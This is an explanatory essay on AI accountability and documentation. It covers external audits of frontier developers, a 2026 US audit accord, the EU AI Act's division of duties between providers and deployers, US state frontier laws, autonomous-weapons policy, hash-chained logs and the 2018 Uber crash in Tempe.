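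Outside testers' conclusions depend on what the developer shows them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of information about a company's own tests. At the lowest level, the company answers yes-or-no questions, which tell a tester only whether it ran a test. A more open company also explains its methods and gives sample sizes and confidence intervals. The most open companies share full transcripts, so the tester can check whether they scored the results correctly.

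Unlike a test, an audit covers the organisation as well as the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most advanced developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to verify companies' claims by examining the inner workings of models, reading records of decisions and interviewing staff. An auditor of a self-driving fleet, for example, could read the original test logs and ask the safety drivers how often they took control.

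Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. This is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the next level, which requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A clean audit today therefore depends largely on the company's honesty, and the audit report should state this prominently.

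Companies usually pay the auditors who examine them, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want other ways of paying for audits, and standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These precautions are sensible, but several of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI systems and could gain business from it.

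Unpaid testers can still depend on a developer for access to information. METR worked on the Claude Mythos 5.2 card under an unpaid agreement, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see confidential information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers having outside assessors work within the developer. They could observe decisions as staff make them, which helps to detect claims that are false from the start. But assessors who share an office with the staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them.

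Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. The fleet's auditor might write that the stopping time is valid for software version 4.2 and up to five vehicles per overseer. If the grocery chain then gave the overseer a sixth vehicle, the finding would lapse.

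### The auditors due by the end of 2026

A voluntary agreement in the United States is about to test how much outside audits add. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that President Trump had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but the White House published some after a meeting with the companies on 3 December.

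By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker commitment for the boards, which "will aim" to have an independent committee review compliance by the same date.

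Whether the companies have hired auditors will be easy to check, but hiring them would prove little by itself. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the one for the minimum standards. This could be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter. But if they wait and then check each company only against its own rules, a company with lax rules could easily pass.

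A better test in early 2027 would be whether each company has published its auditor's terms. The terms should state what the auditor may see, which criteria it will use, who can end the contract and what happens after a model update. They should also state which findings will become public, since the commitments Stan lists do not require the companies to publish any. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October Reuters report about a fight over what independent reviews of AI companies should make public.

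### The dispute over disclosure

Companies may withhold details of their computing infrastructure because they regard it as a competitive advantage, and copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. Wan and colleagues doubt that such pressures fully explain the secrecy, because IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on the resources behind its model. But IBM may have less to protect, since it put the total cost of one Granite model at only about $10 million. A stronger argument against these reasons for secrecy is that they mostly apply to how a company built its model. The fleet's manufacturer can publish the conditions in which its vehicles fail to detect cyclists without revealing how it trained the software.

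A full transcript of a test for dangerous abilities might contain hazardous information, and a precise account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help an attacker. These risks are a good reason to restrict transcripts, but not to withhold every summary. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index described how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, though both have cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information.

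Documentation also takes staff time. One company declined to take part in the Transparency Index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Reading the documents is becoming cheap, as the *AI Transparency Atlas* project scored 50 models for less than $3 in total, but tests and careful writing still cost money, which burdens small companies more. However, a developer needs to know its system's limits before release anyway, so publication mainly adds the cost of editing and legal review.

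Some system cards run to hundreds of pages, which makes it hard to answer the objection that nobody reads them. One response is to write shorter, more standard documents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" for models that anyone can download. The card has a section for known failures and gaps in testing, and tick-boxes for whether the model can run code, browse the web or use files. A form like this takes minutes to read, but a ticked "code execution" box does not show what happens when the code is wrong.

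Publishing different versions for different readers deals with more of these objections. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while the public gets a summary or a version with sensitive passages removed. For the fleet, this might mean:

| Reader | Version |
|---|---|
| Road authority | Full test records, failures, software versions and audit report |
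| Depot manager and overseer | Two pages on permitted conditions, known failures and when to stop a vehicle |
| Cyclists and other members of the public | One page on where the vehicles operate, how often they miss people, who checked this and how to complain |

However, a company could remove embarrassing passages and call them sensitive. Someone who has seen the full version should therefore confirm that the shorter versions are fair, and the public version should list the subjects of the missing passages. If the manufacturer removed the miss rate for children from the public page, its auditor could refuse to sign the page.

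## Which duties fall on designers and which on operators?

Designers know how they built and tested a system, while operators know where it is used, who oversees it and whom it affects. Each needs information that only the other has, so a law on documentation has to require both to share it. The European Union's AI Act sets out these duties in detail, but most of its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Three US states regulate only the developers of the most advanced models, and weapons have separate rules.

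### What each side knows

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a hospital uses it to shortlist nurses. In the company's tests, the program wrongly rejected 6% of suitable applicants who had worked continuously, but 18% of those with a career break of more than two years. Only 10% of the test applicants had such a break, so the overall rate was 7.2%. The hospital is trying to attract nurses who left work to raise children, and 40% of its applicants have had a long break. The program's overall rate there would be 10.8%, so it would wrongly reject 54 of 500 suitable applicants instead of 36.

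The company cannot calculate this figure because it does not know who applies to the hospital, and the hospital cannot calculate it unless the company discloses both rates.

The AI Act calls the company the provider and the hospital the deployer. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, so a contract that gives a duty to "the operator" may be ambiguous.

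Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and the safety components of surgical robots.

### The duties in the AI Act

| Subject | Designer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Design and tests | Writes technical documentation before release and keeps it current | No equivalent duty |
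| Logs | Builds in automatic recording and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls |
| Capabilities and limits | States them in the instructions for use | Uses the system according to the instructions |
| Human oversight | Builds in oversight measures or specifies them for the operator | Assigns competent people with training, authority and support |
| Problems in use | Monitors the system after release | Monitors it, reports problems and suspends use if necessary |

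According to *Article 11* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, the technical documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that officially assess products) to understand. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept.

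The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex IV* requires the documentation to cover at least the system's intended purpose, its version, the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions, and what the designer optimised the system to do. The designer must also provide test logs, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so an investigator would have a name to start with, which the IEEE's registration list does not provide. The designer must also explain why its performance measures suit the system. If the software company measured only the overall rate of 7.2%, it would have to justify using a figure that doesn't show the problem with career breaks.

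Operators receive a different document, the instructions for use. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the operator can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover risks from foreseeable misuse, the oversight measures, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Because the instructions must be correct, a designer that fills in every entry but gives a false figure would still break the rule.

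The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12* requires designers to build systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and supervise it in use. Designers must keep any logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and operators have the same minimum, unless other laws provide otherwise.

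Designers and operators share the duty of human oversight. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the designer must make a system that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. The designer can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The designer must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a designer has some room to argue that a particular measure is unnecessary.

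When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control or asylum work.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the operator's main duties. The hospital would have to follow the instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and tell applicants that it uses the program to help make decisions about them. If it had reason to think that the program could be dangerous even when staff followed the instructions, it would have to inform the company and the authorities and suspend use. After a serious incident, it would have to tell the company immediately,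 and then the authorities.

Operators must follow the instructions, so a designer might try to protect itself by forbidding every use that could go wrong. The definition of "intended purpose" limits this tactic because it covers sales materials and promotional statements as well as the instructions. If the company advertised its program to hospitals as a way to recruit returning nurses, it could not easily claim that it never intended the program for people with career breaks.

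### One known limit, from test to overseer

The path from the company's test to the hospital's recruiter has several stages, and the information could get lost at any of them.

| Stage | What should happen | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An engineer measures the two rates, 6% and 18%, and signs the report | Annex IV |
| Technical documentation | The company records the higher rate as a limit and describes the risk to applicants | Article 11, Annex IV |
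| Instructions for use | The company tells the hospital both rates and which applicants are affected | Article 13 |
| Oversight measure | The company specifies that a person must read each CV with a long break before rejecting the applicant | Articles 13 and 14 |
| Assignment | The hospital gives this job to a trained recruiter who can overrule the program | Article 26 |
| Overseer's instructions | "If the applicant has had a break of more than two years, read the CV before you look at the ranking" | No explicit rule |
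| Feedback | The recruiter notices that the program also rejects many nurses who trained abroad, and the hospital tells the company | Article 26 |

If the company wrote only that "results may vary for applicants with unusual careers", the statement would be true but nearly useless. It would probably also fall short of Article 13, which requires the company to state the level of accuracy and the circumstances that affect it. But the article requires separate results for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the company could argue that people with career breaks are not such a group.

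The weakest point is between the hospital and its recruiter. The company must supply the program so that she can understand its limits, and the hospital must make sure she is trained, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires anyone to put this particular limit into her instructions. The hospital could send her on a half-day software course that didn't cover career breaks and leave the full instructions in a shared folder.

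She also needs time. If each year the program rejects 300 applicants with long breaks and she spends five minutes on each CV, the work takes 25 hours. The hospital's duty to give overseers "the necessary support" should cover those hours, but the Act does not define the phrase.

These articles also do not explicitly require anyone to test whether the recruiter catches the program's mistakes. The company has to design for effective oversight without knowing her workload, and the hospital can assign a well-qualified person without checking how she performs. This omission is serious because experiments have found that trained people often approve wrong outputs. The hospital could test her cheaply by planting errors, in this case using invented CVs from suitable applicants with career breaks. It should send the result to the company, which could then tell other customers whether its recommended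 measure works.

### When an operator becomes the designer

An operator can take on the designer's duties without writing any software. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* describes three ways in which this happens:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system
- it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

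If the hospital sold the CV program to other hospitals under its own brand, for example, it would become the provider, although a contract could leave some duties with the software company. A hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would also become a provider, because recruitment is a high-risk use. It would then need technical documentation for a product whose development it knows almost nothing about.

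To deal with this, the Act requires the original designer to cooperate with the new one. An amendment of July 2026 specified that, where relevant, the original designer must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, access for targeted testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Under the amendment, designers who breach this duty can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

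The original designer owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a company that never tested its chatbot for recruitment and does not want to be responsible when others use it that way. But one sentence in the terms of use can leave the hospital with all the designer's duties, without knowing the system as well as the designer does. A careful hospital would not use the chatbot for recruitment, so the greater risk is that a busy recruiter pastes in 50 CVs and nobody at the hospital realises that it may now have to meet a provider's duties.

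### The dates and the dispute over the delay

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. The main dates for documentation are now:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models began |
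| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to fine providers of those models |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

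The main argument for the delay is that companies lacked detailed standards to follow. A company that conforms to an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Without the rest, each company would have to work out for itself how much accuracy or oversight is enough, and might have to redo its documentation later. According to the amending regulation, national authorities and assessment arrangements were also late, and keeping the original date did not justify the extra costs.

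The argument against the delay is that much of the documentation does not depend on a standard. The software company can already record that its program wrongly rejects 18% of suitable applicants with career breaks. During the 16-month delay, it can sell the program without having to tell buyers this under the Act, and applicants suffer the consequences. The delay may not even solve the problem, because the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after release is not due until 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

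Some critics of the delay think the rules themselves are too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes, which are "more cosmetic than real", postpone the rules without fixing them.

The delay is easier to defend for formal assessments than for the duty to tell operators about known limits. Legislators could have postponed only the assessments. This would have caused some extra work, because technical documentation has to show compliance with requirements whose details are still unsettled. But designers must update their documentation anyway, and adding a reference to a standard takes much less effort than finding out years later what somebody knew in 2026.

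The postponement will have effects long after 2027 because of an exemption for existing systems. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers operators, so the hospital would have no duties under Article 26 for an exempt CV program. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that already work, but it also gives the software company a reason to release its program by November 2027 and then avoid major improvements, including one that would reduce the 18%.

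In the meantime, providers and deployers have a more general duty concerning their staff's "AI literacy." The Act originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. Since the amendment, they only have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. The hospital could probably comply by offering the recruiter a suitable course.

### Why the delivery fleet is different

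The Act's high-risk duties would not apply directly to the grocery chain's small delivery vehicles, although the vehicles could kill someone. EU lawmakers left AI requirements for some products, including motor vehicles, to each product's own legislation, and the 2026 amendment added machinery to this group. The delivery vehicles could count as motor vehicles or machinery, depending on their design, but the result would be similar.

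The Commission has to add requirements to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. Under the amending regulation, these must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including documentation, instructions, logs and design for oversight, and its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. The manufacturer would therefore have to tell the grocery chain about the vehicles' poor performance on wet nights. But the amending regulation does not list Article 26, so the AI Act would not require the chain to give its overseer training, authority or support.

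Other laws may fill part of this gap, since employers have general duties for workplace safety and cities can regulate their streets. The simplest solution would be for the road authority to copy the operator's duties into the permit. The authority could then add requirements that Article 26 lacks, such as a limit of five vehicles per overseer and regular tests with planted hazards.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

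Providers of general-purpose models already have to document them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53* requires one set of documents for the authorities, who can request details of training and testing and the results of evaluations, and another for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The second set must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations. Providers must also publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright.

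Builders may receive less information about failures than the authorities do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documents for builders cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and information about the data used for training and testing. Test results and known failures are not on the list. A builder can reasonably argue that it needs them to understand a model's limitations, but the general wording leaves room for dispute.

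Since 31 July 2026, builders have been able to use a form to take such a dispute to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that they must give reasons and identify themselves, though the Commission keeps complaints confidential. A small company may still hesitate to complain about the only supplier whose model its product can run on. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can use a separate whistleblower tool.

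Developers of free and open-source models do not have to produce either set of documents if the models' weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the Commission treats the models as posing systemic risk. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations could pose such a risk. A builder can run its own tests on a model with public weights, but cannot learn from the weights which tests the original developer ran or what went wrong.

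A similar gap exists for companies that adapt somebody else's model. The Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴ operations. Most companies that fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) use far less. Even a company above the threshold has to document only its own changes.

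The rule protects small companies from having to describe a model they did not create. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, because a short round of training can remove safeguards or make answers worse in one language. The original developer's documentation would then be out of date, and Article 53 would not require the company that modified the model to correct it. If that company used the modified model in a high-risk system, however, Annex IV would require a description of the changes.

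### Agents assembled from other companies' parts

The allocation of duties is least clear for software agents that combine several companies' products. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes a financial adviser made up of separate agents for analysing data, planning trades, carrying them out and evaluating the risks. Each agent may run on a different model and call on outside services, such as a search engine, that influence its behaviour while it works. Even if every supplier tested its own part, the combination could behave in ways that none of them had seen.

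Suppose a small firm assembles an office agent from such parts and sells it as a general assistant. The hospital then starts using it to rank applicants.

| Part | Supplier | Duty to pass information to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A large developer | Must inform companies that build on the model, but its duty to the hospital is unclear |
| Email connector | Volunteers, under an open-source licence | None |
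| Web search | A search company | Unclear, as it may not know that the agent exists |
| Complete agent | The small firm | Must cooperate, unless it has ruled out high-risk uses |

The firm is not a model provider, because it did not train the model, and it is not the provider of a high-risk system, because it did not sell the agent for recruitment. The hospital became the provider when it changed the agent's purpose, but it may be unable to get the information it needs to meet its duties. The firm may have no duty to document the agent's limits, even though it is the only party that could test the whole agent before sale.

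Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to have a written agreement with any third party whose model, tool or service it uses in the system, specifying what information and help the supplier will give. But Schnurr points out that even a provider that accepts responsibility for the agent may be unable to sign all these agreements, because it may not know who supplies its suppliers. A search company may also not know that an agent has started to use its service for high-risk work.

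Schnurr proposes that information should be passed along between companies that already have contracts with each other. If a provider has three suppliers and each relies on four other companies, the provider would need 15 agreements to deal with them all directly. In a chain, it would need only 3, and its suppliers would collect information from the other 12 companies. Suppliers would have duties under Article 25 only if they had a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. They could also exclude high-risk uses, unless they had marketed their product for such uses or knowingly accepted them.

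A chain is more practical, but details can be lost as information passes along it. An engineer's note that "the model invents qualifications in 4% of summaries" might become "summaries may contain errors" by the time it reached the hospital. Each supplier would also have a commercial reason to understate its product's faults. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 contains little about duties further up the chain and asks for guidance. The proposal would also limit the duties of large technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which it appeared, although the publisher states that the views are the author's own.

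The EU AI Act would be clearer if it had a separate role for the company that puts an agent's parts together. The IEEE's accountability criteria already include an "integrator", who has to test the result. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) likewise distinguishes integrators from companies that create, fine-tune or deploy models. An integrator could be required to list the parts and their versions, test the complete agent on the advertised tasks, and tell customers what it has not tested. These duties would be fairly modest and would not require the integrator to obtain anybody's trade secrets.

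### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have taken a narrower approach. Their laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") models and mainly address catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The law forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects whistleblowers.

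*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

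| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Main duties on operators | None | None | None |

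The Illinois audits may turn out to be the most useful of these measures, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it said it would do in its published framework.

None of the three laws would help the hospital much. The company that makes the CV program is probably far too small to be covered, and wrongly rejecting nurses is not a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. A firm that assembles agents from other companies' models would usually not be covered either. Nor do the laws require a hospital to train its overseers or report mistakes to the designer. Concentrating on a few developers makes sense for dangers that arise from the model itself and could affect people anywhere, but it does little about harm that depends on where the system is used, for what task and who is in charge.

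### Weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or require a person to approve each shot.

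It divides duties between designers and users much as the AI Act does. Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions and give it an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed forces have to provide training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can do and where it fails. Those who authorise or use it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. If a change, such as further machine learning, alters how the weapon operates, the department has to test it again.

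Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces use them. Some weapons are exempt, including some human-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Because one department buys, tests and uses the weapons, it can order designers and operators to share information more easily than the EU can. But it also judges the result and can change or waive its own rules, so outsiders depend on Congress, the courts or the press to find out whether it followed them.

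No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 governments asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The governments left open whether the agreement would be binding. Drafts from the talks called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The talks run by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Support is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where 166 countries voted in December 2024 to hold further consultations and only 3 voted against.

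## After harm, can the records show who must answer?

Logs can usually show what a system did in the seconds before an accident, and often what its overseer did. They are much less likely to show who made the earlier decisions that left the overseer as the last safeguard. After a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, investigators could reconstruct the failures of both the company and its employee, but a criminal court convicted only the employee. Logs also don't help if the company that holds them doesn't read them or hand them over, as later cases involving Tesla and Anthropic show.

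### What a log needs

When the delivery vehicle turns across the cycle lane, software, a data link and a person all act within a few seconds. An investigator needs to know what each did and in what order.

| Item | Example from the accident | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Raw pictures from the left camera, with spray on the lens | Could anyone have seen the cyclist? |
| System version | Software version 4.2 | Which test results apply? |
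| Action | Detected nothing; began to turn at 12 km/h | What did the software do, and on what basis? |
| Permissions | Head of operations allowed wet-road trips until 20:00 | Who let the vehicle be there? |
| Alerts | None sent | Did the overseer get a warning? |
| Human responses | Overseer opened this vehicle's camera view 4 seconds after the impact | What did people do? |
| Synchronised times | All clocks within 0.05 seconds of a common reference | In what order did things happen? |

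The entry for alerts is useful only if the vehicle also makes a numbered entry at regular intervals when nothing is happening. Otherwise, investigators can't tell whether the vehicle sent no alert or the log stopped working.

Records made using different clocks can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the vehicle records that it sent a warning at 19:42:07.0, and the control room records that the overseer pressed the stop button at 19:42:06.5. She seems to have acted before the warning. But if the control room's clock is two seconds slow, she pressed the button a second and a half after it. Investigators can be sure of the order only if the recorded gap is larger than the two clocks' possible errors added together. If each clock could be wrong by 2 seconds, they could not order events recorded less than 4 seconds apart. The vehicle has less time than that to start braking.

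In the 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE recommended audit trails for autonomous weapons, partly because people can easily use such weapons in covert attacks that nobody can trace to them. According to the draft's summary, audit trails "guaranteeing accountability" ensure meaningful human control. This claim is too strong, because an audit trail can show whether a commander had control, and may make the commander more careful, but cannot provide that control.

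The tamper-proof records of authorisation that IEEE calls for would protect the overseer as well as the public. If the grocery chain could add a clearance to the log after the accident, it could make her appear to have approved the turn.

### How linked fingerprints expose changes

No storage is completely tamper-proof, especially when the company with a reason to change the log also owns the equipment. Changes are easier to detect than to prevent. To detect them, engineers use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, and even a tiny change gives a different one. If the program uses each entry's fingerprint to help calculate the next one, the entries form a chain in which each fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries.

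In a toy version, each fingerprint is 7 times the previous one plus the vehicle's speed, reduced to the last two digits. The chain starts from 30. The first entry records the vehicle doing 24 km/h where the limit was 20, and somebody later changes that entry to hide the speeding.

| Entry | Original speed | Original fingerprint | Altered speed | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 34 | 20 | 30 |
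| 2 | 18 | 56 | 18 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 96 |

The forger changed only the first speed, but all three fingerprints are now different. In this toy version, the forger could easily adjust another speed to get back to 92. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint.

The forger can still recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider has to hold a fingerprint for comparison. The vehicle could send its latest fingerprint to the road authority every minute and immediately after a collision. The authority would then have 92 on file, and a log ending in 96 would not match. The authority would learn nothing about customers or routes, because nobody can reconstruct the log from a fingerprint. The company could still rewrite any entries made since the vehicle last sent a fingerprint, so the interval should be short.

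A match proves that nobody has changed the entries since the authority received the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true. If the manufacturer had programmed the vehicle to record 20 km/h whatever its speed, the chain would preserve the false figure. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the vehicle never logged or restore a deleted log. A mismatch shows that something changed, but either a dishonest manager or a faulty disk could have caused it.

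### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber was both designer and operator, and its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the overseer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and Uber gave it a comprehensive set of data from the vehicle. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines that data with video, phone records and the log of a tablet that overseers used to report problems.

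| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
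| 1.5 | Classifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because she has taken over | Turns the steering wheel |

The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

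The system detected Herzberg early enough but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not take her steady progress across the road into account. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this, since its training course used motorised dummies to teach overseers to watch for them. Its vehicles had also already driven the route about 50,000 times.

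Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently for no reason. The system used that second to check the hazard or let the overseer take over, but it did not alert her when the second began. Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could brake at about 9 on that road. If braking at the limit could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to make it less severe.

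A rough calculation shows the possible effect of this last choice. The vehicle was travelling at 19.3 metres per second when the system recognised the emergency, about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared over that distance, its speed at impact would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph). This assumes the brakes reach full force at once, which Uber's separate limit on sudden changes in braking would have prevented.

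Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation's track test also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

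The records were equally damaging for Vasquez. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The cabin video showed her looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, and she glanced that way 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive overseer would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

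Uber could have discovered this earlier. It filmed its overseers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber's few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 overseers breaking its phone rules. About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped putting a second employee in each vehicle, which allowed it to run more vehicles.

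Even with all this evidence, a slight communication delay meant the NTSB could not establish whether the system had started to slow the vehicle before Vasquez took the wheel.

### Who answered for it

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of overseers and failure to deal with their complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But the NTSB investigates accidents to improve safety and does not assign blame. US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accident.

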